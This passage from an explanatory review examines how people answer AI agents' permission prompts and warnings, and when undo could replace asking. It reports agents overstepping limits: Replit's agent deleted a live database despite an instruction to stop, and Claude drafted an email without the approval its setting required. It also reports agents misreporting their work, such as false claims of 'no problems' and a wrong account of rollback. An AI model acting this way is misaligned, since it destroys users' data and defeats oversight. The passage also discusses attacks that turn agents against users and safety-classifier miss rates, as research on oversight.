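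A clear summary can also make people trust a bad result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company judge whether a browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half the answers were wrong. Participants sometimes saw only the agent's record of its steps, and sometimes also saw a list of the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent had assessed as met.

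With the list, people who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference far too small to mean much with 12 people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. This may be partly because the ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded it had met a requirement, the list showed a tick.

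This is a good reason for a prompt to take its facts from a source other than the agent's account of itself. Hossain and colleagues' system takes them from a separate record of which files the agent has read and copied. In a test without human participants, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A user who came to rely on its statements would find it hard to notice the seven violations it missed.

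Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had caught a fault in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 36 people did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect, although participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. People fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" is asking people to report this same confidence. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they didn't.

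Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether people become more careful after seeing the agent make a mistake. In some tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. People caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are too small to show how large the drop is, but they suggest that a past mistake doesn't keep users alert for long.

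Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied supervision on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and, before or after that, watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, and skipping the rest of it counted as objecting. People avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. (These counts come from the paper's table, although its text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16.) Averaged over all 16, people avoided the manipulation 85% of the time as supervisors and 72% on their own.

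Much of that success seems to be due to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 at least 91% of the time. They avoided the other five 54% of the time on average, which was still better than the 33% for people working alone. Some of the improvement also came from supervisors abandoning the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. The study counted that as avoiding the manipulation, even if the user would have lost something they wanted.

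Supervisors also reported noticing manipulation less often than when they worked alone, and they tended to look only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest item. If the prompt gave the agent's reason, such as "I chose this one because it was the cheapest", the user could at least check it.

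Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when an attacker had turned an agent against them. They concluded that warnings should interrupt the user and be easy to verify.

### Partial help and outright refusal

If people answer prompts this badly, a developer may be tempted to make the agent refuse more often, or help only in part. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Let Them Down Easy!*, 2025) asked 480 people to rate a chatbot's responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as one for jokes that might be used to offend someone. The responses ranged from a flat "I can't answer that" to complete help.

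People liked complete help best, whether the study had given them an innocent motive or a harmful one. Their next choice was what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested something else ranked between those two. This fits an earlier finding, described in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), that brief denials frustrate people more than informative ones.

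In partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, the agent gives a deliberately vague or incomplete response without telling the user that it is holding anything back. An agent asked to cancel a user's home insurance might give a friendly explanation of how cancellations usually work, and the user might not realise that the policy was still running. In this respect partial compliance is close to the opposite of warn-then-comply, in which the agent tells the user about the risk and then does everything they asked.

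So the ratings don't show that partial help treats people better than a refusal does. People may have liked partial help because they didn't notice what was missing, and the study had no follow-up in which they could find out. The participants, all in the United States, were also playing assigned roles and rating single replies written in advance. None of the replies gave a warning and then full help on request, so the study doesn't show how people would rate that. The results do give a developer who has to refuse a reason to explain the refusal and offer an alternative.

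### Catching an error and accepting a risk

Most of these experiments tested whether people catch an agent's error. The planted command, the raw invoices and the faulty code were wrong whatever the participant wanted, so the researchers could count mistakes. Yan's travel insurance was closer to a matter of taste, which made the scoring doubtful. None of the experiments gave participants a true warning about something they had asked for and had good reason to want.

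This matters for how far automation can replace the prompt. If the aim is to catch errors, Anthropic's results suggest that a classifier should do most of the checking. It could notice that an agent was about to cancel the wrong insurance policy, but it can't accept a week without cover on the user's behalf. After auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Either is fine for a wrong command. But if the agent responded to a block by moving the cancellation to the 15th without telling the user, it would be back to quiet rescheduling. Accepting the gap in cover still requires asking the user, even though people have a poor record at answering such prompts.

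They might do better here, because they have more reason to read a warning about their own house than a command on a stranger's test machine, and the warning may include something they don't know. They might also do worse, since judging a gap in cover takes more thought than recognising a destructive command. An experiment could settle this if it counted an informed yes as a success. Redmiles and colleagues' simulated bank account would be a good starting point, but it would need 50 routine prompts followed by a warning from an agent.

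## Usage logs and surveys from deployed agents

Usage logs avoid one weakness of the experiments because users have their own files at stake. Most of the public data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic account, from August 2026, puts the figure at 97%. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task and ask whether to start, and users reject 39% of those plans.

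The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful. The agent may have improved, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way. The gap between commands and plans is more informative.

### Why people approve commands and reject plans

Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more than permission prompts. That is probably true, but a gap would remain even if people read both with equal care.

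Most commands are safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Only 0.8% of actions through the API appeared to be irreversible. If the same is true of Claude Code, even careful users could approve nearly every prompt.

Plans are also much rarer than command prompts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly from Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions contain about 670 tool calls (single steps such as reading a file or running a command) for every plan shown to a user. Most steps don't need approval, but people still see far more command prompts than plans, so it is more practical for them to read the plans.

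Finally, a plan gives people more to disagree with. Users may reject a safe plan because it isn't how they would do the job and they want a better one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. About 54% said the agent had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The published logs fit this pattern. Plans made up only 0.1% of all the agent's steps, but submitting a plan was its last step in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

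The 39% therefore shows that users do say no when they have something to judge, but not how many of the approved commands they had read. It also suggests that the plan is a good place to disclose a risk. If an agent's plan for switching home insurers shows the old policy ending on the 8th and the new one starting on the 15th, the user learns of the gap while they are already looking for things to change.

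### How people escape the prompts

Many users have found ways to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some of these permissions are narrow, but many are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any code in a language such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all users or only to those who wrote rules. About half of the rule writers gave the agent almost unlimited permission if the percentages refer only to them, and nearly all did if the percentages refer to all users.

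People can also click "don't ask again" or switch the prompts off. Sixty-two percent of users had done one or the other for shell commands at some point, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. If users exempt their most routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, which makes such a high rate more worrying. The least patient users may also have dropped out of the count, which would make the rate look less worrying than it is.

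Some people switch prompts off with good reason, because they run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't reach much of value. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts took place in a sandbox.

Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that most products let users widen an agent's permissions during a session but not narrow them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. In one of them, Claude Cowork, which works with files on a user's computer, they could find no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder they had granted. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened sessions kept it. By contrast, a user's decision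 to override a certificate warning in Chrome expires after a week.

### Flagged sessions and automatic checking

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where a classifier checks actions instead, the figure was 2.4%.

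Users in this comparison chose how to work rather than being randomly assigned. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on systems where mistakes have serious consequences, which is when Anthropic advises it.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. In this invented example, the two ways of working are equally dangerous, but the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode:

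| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Sessions flagged for any reason | 317 | 833 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so readers can't rule this out. It also doesn't explain how the grading model treated actions that the user approved at a prompt but never asked for. If those counted as unrequested, users may have knowingly accepted the risk of some of the harm recorded under manual approval. The comparison is still some evidence for auto mode, especially since the gap held at every level of severity, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands.

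On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

According to Anthropic's earlier account, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 by agents working for the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

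In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A confirmation prompt that names the specific action removes that ambiguity if the user reads it.

### Experienced users and interruptions

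In the February 2026 study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

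Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the study included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so those with 750 sessions by its publication on 18 February had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users are unusual, and they may have been happy to let the agent work alone from the start. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can say no at the prompt.

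Interrupting is also a poor substitute for a warning. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was a dangerous action. Someone watching the screen can halt a long rewrite of their code, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before they read it.

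The agent can also choose to stop and ask a question, separately from the software's automatic permission prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

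Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions. In their logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The difference may come from the developers, who worked on open-source projects and had volunteered their logs, or from how each study identified questions. If 11% of the stops in these logs, too, were requests for approval, Claude Code asked for approval unprompted about once in 300 turns. That may be often enough, since most turns may contain nothing that needs approval.

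The same developers objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. They were clearly paying attention to the results, but objecting afterwards does little good if an action can't be reversed.

### What practitioners say they do

Logs don't record why people click. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to write a survey that 115 people completed. The questions about permission went to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for it or weren't sure whether they had.

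Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. Nearly a third were more careful at work than on personal projects, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

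Looking harder at deletions is a sensible habit, but it helps only if the prompt reveals that the action is a deletion.

Refusing an agent's request may also fail to limit what it does. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It then stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits he had meant to set. Agents are often designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal, which is useful when the user objected only to the method. But if a user has refused to let an agent cancel their insurance on the insurer's website, the agent shouldn't cancel it by email instead.

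In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve some kind of action this way (61%, compared with 67% of the rest).

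Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, and the adjustment may not have captured how heavily they rely on agents. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that general warnings will make users read individual prompts.

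### Why surveys, logs and planted tests disagree

Nearly half of practitioners (47.7%) believe they read requests carefully, yet Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the same share of testers had read carefully and the others had caught nothing, the careful readers would have caught only about 29% of the dangerous commands they saw. Either people overestimate how carefully they read, or careful reading often fails to catch dangerous commands.

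In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, while 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, so answers seem to depend a good deal on how the survey question is worded. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even when the prompt stated the consequence.

The methods also measure different things. A survey records what people believe about their usual behaviour, and the few times they stopped to think may be easier to remember than the many times they didn't. A log records only their answers to the prompts, and a planted test covers a single command in an artificial setting. A developer could honestly say in a survey that she reads anything that looks risky, approve 97% of her prompts, and still miss a planted command.

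A better study would use all these methods on the same people. It could ask developers how carefully they read confirmation prompts, time their responses as Akhawe and Felt did for browser warnings, and, with their consent, occasionally plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. For now, the planted test deserves the most weight in estimating how many harmful actions people catch, because it is the only method that measures this directly.

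### What the prompts show

The high approval rates may also reflect how little information the prompts contain. Wang and colleagues used public documentation to compare what 21 agent products display. Prompts from Manus, a general-purpose agent, and from ChatGPT's Actions feature contain almost nothing beyond the request for permission. Claude Code shows the raw command by default, and a single line like this is the most common form of prompt.

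Some prompts are more informative. Claude Code's prompt for a file edit shows the lines that would change. Google's Gemini CLI includes an explanation of the risk when it requests wider permissions, and the coding agent Devin displays a plan. But the most informative displays usually accompany plans and file edits, while the prompts people see most often contain the least information.

The command "git reset --hard" can discard changes that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. Most programmers know this, but they may not remember that they have unsaved changes. Anthropic's classifier now receives the project's current status before it judges such a command. The confirmation prompt could show the user the same information, for example that the command will discard changes to three files.

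So the 97% mostly reflects how people answer prompts that don't state a risk. It is good evidence that people approve nearly every request when an agent asks for permission dozens of times a day, but weak evidence of how they would answer a rare and specific warning.

### Agents that shop and send email

Almost all of this data comes from people who write software. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API involved software engineering, while e-commerce, finance, customer service and other fields each made up a few per cent at most. There is very little public data on how ordinary users respond when an agent asks permission to buy something or send a message for them.

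When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT in May and June 2026, its ordinary chat mode prompted users before every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without a prompt. OpenAI's high scores for confirmation concern final steps such as sending an email, so they are consistent with this finding. But someone used to the chat mode might reasonably have expected a prompt before the agent opened their inbox.

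The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", yet it once created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They couldn't switch this behaviour off without blocking the tool entirely. A draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen that setting will assume that nothing has happened if the chatbot hasn't asked.

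Shoppers might catch more mistakes than programmers do, since a price and a delivery address are easier to check than a shell command, and a person makes fewer purchases in a day than a coding agent runs commands. They might also catch fewer, because many have never supervised software and aren't used to checking its work. Companies that run shopping agents could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how often users approve each kind of purchase and how often they cancel within a day of approving. Cancellations would be an imperfect measure of regret, as Weinberger and Felt's measure was for browser warnings, but they would help identify some of the careless approvals, which an approval rate doesn't separate from careful ones.

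## Undo as an alternative to asking

Software designers have argued for decades that programs should let people undo an action instead of asking whether they are sure. A shopper who cancels an order an hour after approving it is using a form of undo. If the designers are right, many of an agent's confirmation prompts are unnecessary.

### The case against "Are you sure?"

The argument goes back to the psychologist Donald Norman, whose *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) is about slips, errors in which a person means to do the right thing but does something else. UXmatters (2020) lists the kinds he described, including doing the right thing to the wrong object, such as deleting the wrong file. Norman observed that a confirmation prompt is a poor defence against this because people confirm the act they intend without rechecking its object. In an example from University of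 Alberta lecture slides, a user asks to remove a file called "masterpiece", confirms twice, and says "oops" once the file is gone.

David Platt argued in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005) that confirmation boxes protect nobody and shouldn't exist. Platt, who teaches programming, had never seen anyone answer no to one. He pointed out that nobody has to confirm that they want to start a car or buy groceries, because they can turn off the engine or return the goods. He thought it more efficient to repair the few mistakes people make than to interrupt everyone in the hope of preventing them. In his view, if designers did their job, the only destructive act left on a computer would be emptying the Recycle Bin, and even that should require a special action rather than a prompt.

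In *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo* (*A List Apart*, 2007), Aza Raskin argued that warnings fail because people dismiss them out of habit. After enough repetition, closing a document and clicking "OK" become a single gesture. A louder warning only makes people hurry to get rid of it. If a program makes them type something first, they concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to lose their work. Raskin preferred Gmail's method of deleting a message at once and displaying a link to restore it.

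Both writers overstate how useless prompts are. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, and Twitter's users cancelled or revised 31% of the replies they were asked to review. Raskin's point about typing is only partly right. In experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, retyping made people notice the important text, though some went ahead anyway.

In *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?*, Guido van Rossum (2005), the creator of the Python programming language, answered Raskin's father Jef, who held similar views. Van Rossum thought there were a number of arguments against the extreme position but didn't list them. He agreed that Gmail's link for restoring a discarded draft was far better than a prompt.

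Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, supports keeping a prompt when an action may have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, or when the user may not know what it will do. Undo alone isn't enough if people don't realise they have made a mistake. According to the guide, a good confirmation never states the obvious and always gives a reason not to proceed. This is close to warn-then-comply, whereas Platt and Raskin mostly had slips in mind.

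Microsoft also advises designers to remove a prompt if about 98% of people would give the same answer, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. This rule is too crude for an agent. In the earlier folder example, users wanted 99 out of 100 deletions, but the prompt was still worth showing because the unwanted deletion cost them £1,000.

### Few experiments compare the two

Experiments that directly compare undo with confirmation are hard to find. *UndoPort* (2023) compared several kinds of undo for people moving around in virtual reality, but its baseline was no undo rather than a confirmation prompt. *Just Undo It* (2024), also set in virtual reality, found that undo made people feel more successful, though they weren't necessarily so. In UXmatters' *"Are You Sure?" Versus Undo* (2020), a designer recalls trying a confirmation prompt that appeared beside the item.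 Everyone preferred it, but they performed badly with it, so he switched to undo.

The designers' rule therefore rests mainly on reasoning and practice. The experiments on habituation support its claim that prompts fail, but they don't show that people who skip a prompt would notice the damage afterwards and reverse it.

Undo may also make people less careful. Participants in *Just Undo It* said they were "not afraid to make mistakes" and were willing to take risks. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) argue in *Alas I am Undone* that this is dangerous if undo sometimes fails. In Microsoft Word 5.1, for example, switching to the outline view disabled undo, so someone who had learned to experiment freely could lose work that a more cautious person would have kept. Word 6 fixed this and let people undo up to 100 commands, but a user who went back too far and then touched the space bar could no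 longer redo any of them.

If undo makes people less careful, the harm depends on how often undo fails. If it works for 99% of mistakes, people would have to make more than 100 times as many mistakes to lose more than they would without it. If it works for only half, they would have to make more than twice as many. An agent that handles both files and email is risky because a user who gets used to reversing its edits may stop checking its emails too.

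### How undo works and what it needs

Every form of undo depends on someone noticing the error in time. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) explains that people usually notice slips easily if they can see the result, because it differs from what they intended. A mistaken plan is much harder to notice. Each step goes as expected, which can even make the person more confident, and the error may go unnoticed for hours or days.

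The most familiar mechanism is to save earlier versions. The software copies a file before the agent changes it, and puts the copy back if the user objects. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

- The saved record must be complete.
- The user, or the agent acting for them, must be able to put it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

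Their experiments show that restoring the exact earlier state can do harm. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the whole saved copy always erased the colleague's work. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. Similarly, deleting a database table the agent had created destroyed a row someone had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

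Software with a trash folder moves a deleted item there instead of destroying it, but the user has to look there before the folder is emptied to recover the item. Coding agents often delete files from the command line, which normally bypasses the trash.

Another method is to delay the action. *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* (Matuschak, 2023) explains that Gmail lets people "undo" sending an email by waiting several seconds before sending it. That is long enough for someone who has just clicked the wrong button, but an agent's user may not be watching and could need hours. The delay must also do no harm, and one reader of Raskin's article objected to delaying email because people use it for urgent business.

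An agent can also work on a copy, which leaves the originals untouched until the user applies the changes. This works only if the agent does nothing that takes effect outside the copy before then, such as sending an email or making a payment, and if somebody reviews the changes properly. The review is a confirmation prompt, so people may come to approve the changes by habit. But it comes once for the whole job, and people can see what the agent did instead of what it proposed to do.

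Finally, the agent can take a compensating action, such as asking for a refund. Database designers have organised long transactions this way since the 1980s, in a pattern called a saga. Each step has a matching step that offsets it, and if a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. An agent that books a flight and then finds no hotel would cancel the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system that applies sagas to AI agents, and proposes another that works out the recovery steps in advance so that people can inspect them before approving an action. Compensation requires the other party to cooperate, at a cost the user knows and accepts. It also doesn't reverse every effect of the original action, since a refund doesn't make up for a week without the money.

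### Making an agent's file changes reversible

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how often agents work without these protections. Its 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, include confirmed accidents, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 the agent was acting on automatic approval, and 31 are the cases of uninformative prompts mentioned earlier. (Some reports involved both.)

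Where the reports of accidents and attacks included the relevant details, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of cases were wholly or partly unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Both the 83% and the 40% probably overstate the rates in ordinary use, because people can't report harm they never notice and have little reason to report a file they restored in seconds. Even so, a 60% recovery rate would make undo cheaper than asking in the folder example. At *p* = 0.01, with £100 of effort per recovery, undo would cost £4.60 per request, compared with £8.94 for a prompt.

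The paper's answer is YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the computer's files. It works as follows:

1. The agent's changes go into a separate store. The agent sees the files as if it had changed them, but the originals stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
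4. If a command tries to open a file that the rules don't cover, such as a private security key, YoloFS blocks it and asks the user. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so this question has to come first.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies or discards them. The agent can't apply them itself.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it assumed the damage was part of the task. In one of these, a script copied a project's source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, which the agent considered normal.

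The originals were safe in those three tasks too, but only until the user applied the changes. No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many users would have noticed the missing folder. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a harmful deletion would be easier to overlook in a list of several hundred changes.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS cut permission prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. That count excludes the final review. Each task was a single operation, so reviewing every one would bring the total to about 1.4 prompts and reviews per task, more than the 0.9 prompts without YoloFS. YoloFS should reduce interruptions in a long session, where one review can replace dozens of prompts.

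### When the agent is wrong about recovery

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database.

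Someone who had believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand. False reassurance is just as dangerous. One of the 290 reports describes an agent that announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. Users therefore need a list of changes and a way to reverse them that don't depend on what the agent tells them.

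Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of test and live databases, improved rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases may be the most useful change, because it prevents the damage even if nobody notices the agent's mistake.

The interface can also mislead people. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that previews which steps it would restore and marks the ones it can't. This would reduce the danger that Dix and colleagues describe, since users would know where they still had to be careful.

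### Which actions an agent can take back

The mechanisms suit different kinds of action:

| Action | How to reverse it | What may prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restore a saved version | There is no saved version, or someone has edited the file since |
| Making a booking | Cancel it | The deadline has passed, or the fee is too high |
| Making a payment | Ask for a refund | The recipient refuses or has disappeared |
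| Sending a message | Stop it during a delay, or send a correction | The recipient has already acted on it |
| Disclosing private information | Nothing reverses it, though changing a leaked password limits the harm | Someone has already used the information |

Whether an action can be undone also depends on its direction. A user can usually cancel a hotel booking, but if the agent cancels one by mistake, the hotel may have no rooms left when the user tries to rebook.

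Messages are the hardest actions to classify as reversible or irreversible. *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification as something a follow-up message can offset. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The better classification depends on the harm. If an agent gives a colleague the wrong time for a meeting, a correction repairs nearly all the harm, but no follow-up message can repair the harm of sending that colleague the user's medical records.

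Whether an action can be undone can depend on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts written in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting such as bold type.

Waghmare and Sufi propose that an agent should change things without asking only if the user can restore them exactly, and should tell the user afterwards. If the user could only offset the effect, the agent should ask or stay within a budget they have approved. It should never take an irreversible action on its own authority. They rated 536 tools that agents can use, of which 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. These ratings are uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help,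 only 75 stayed the same. The figures also cover which tools exist, not how often agents use them, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

This policy may not reduce prompts much. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of it to recordings of 1,209 harmless tasks from two agent benchmarks. It would have produced 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of prompting before any change. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one of those 1,904 prompts, because only one of the changes was a suitable file edit. Undo can replace many of a coding agent's prompts, but it seems much less useful for an agent that deals with other people.

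Developers could build more ways to reverse agents' actions, but few have. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback their rarest capability and finds that reversing outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer.

### Cancelling the insurance with a chance to undo

If the agent has chosen the wrong home insurance policy to cancel, delaying the cancellation until midnight gives the user a fair chance of noticing in time. The delay is less likely to help with the gap in cover, which comes from a mistaken plan rather than a slip. The user asked for a cancellation today and is getting one, so nothing looks wrong.

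After midnight, the only remedy is to ask the insurer to reinstate the policy. Suppose the pipe bursts on the 11th and the user discovers the gap on the 12th. The insurer may agree to restart the cover from the 12th, but it is unlikely to pay for damage from the day before.

The agent's message therefore has to mention the seven days without cover, as a confirmation prompt would. But a user who misses the message about midnight loses their insurance, whereas one who misses a prompt keeps it and pays a little over £1 a day for the delay, so in this case the agent should ask and wait.

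By contrast, in the earlier example of buying a policy that excludes floods, the house was left uninsured because the user didn't answer the prompt. If the insurer allows a few days for cancellation, the agent should buy the policy, point out the exclusion, and give the last date the user can cancel without a fee.
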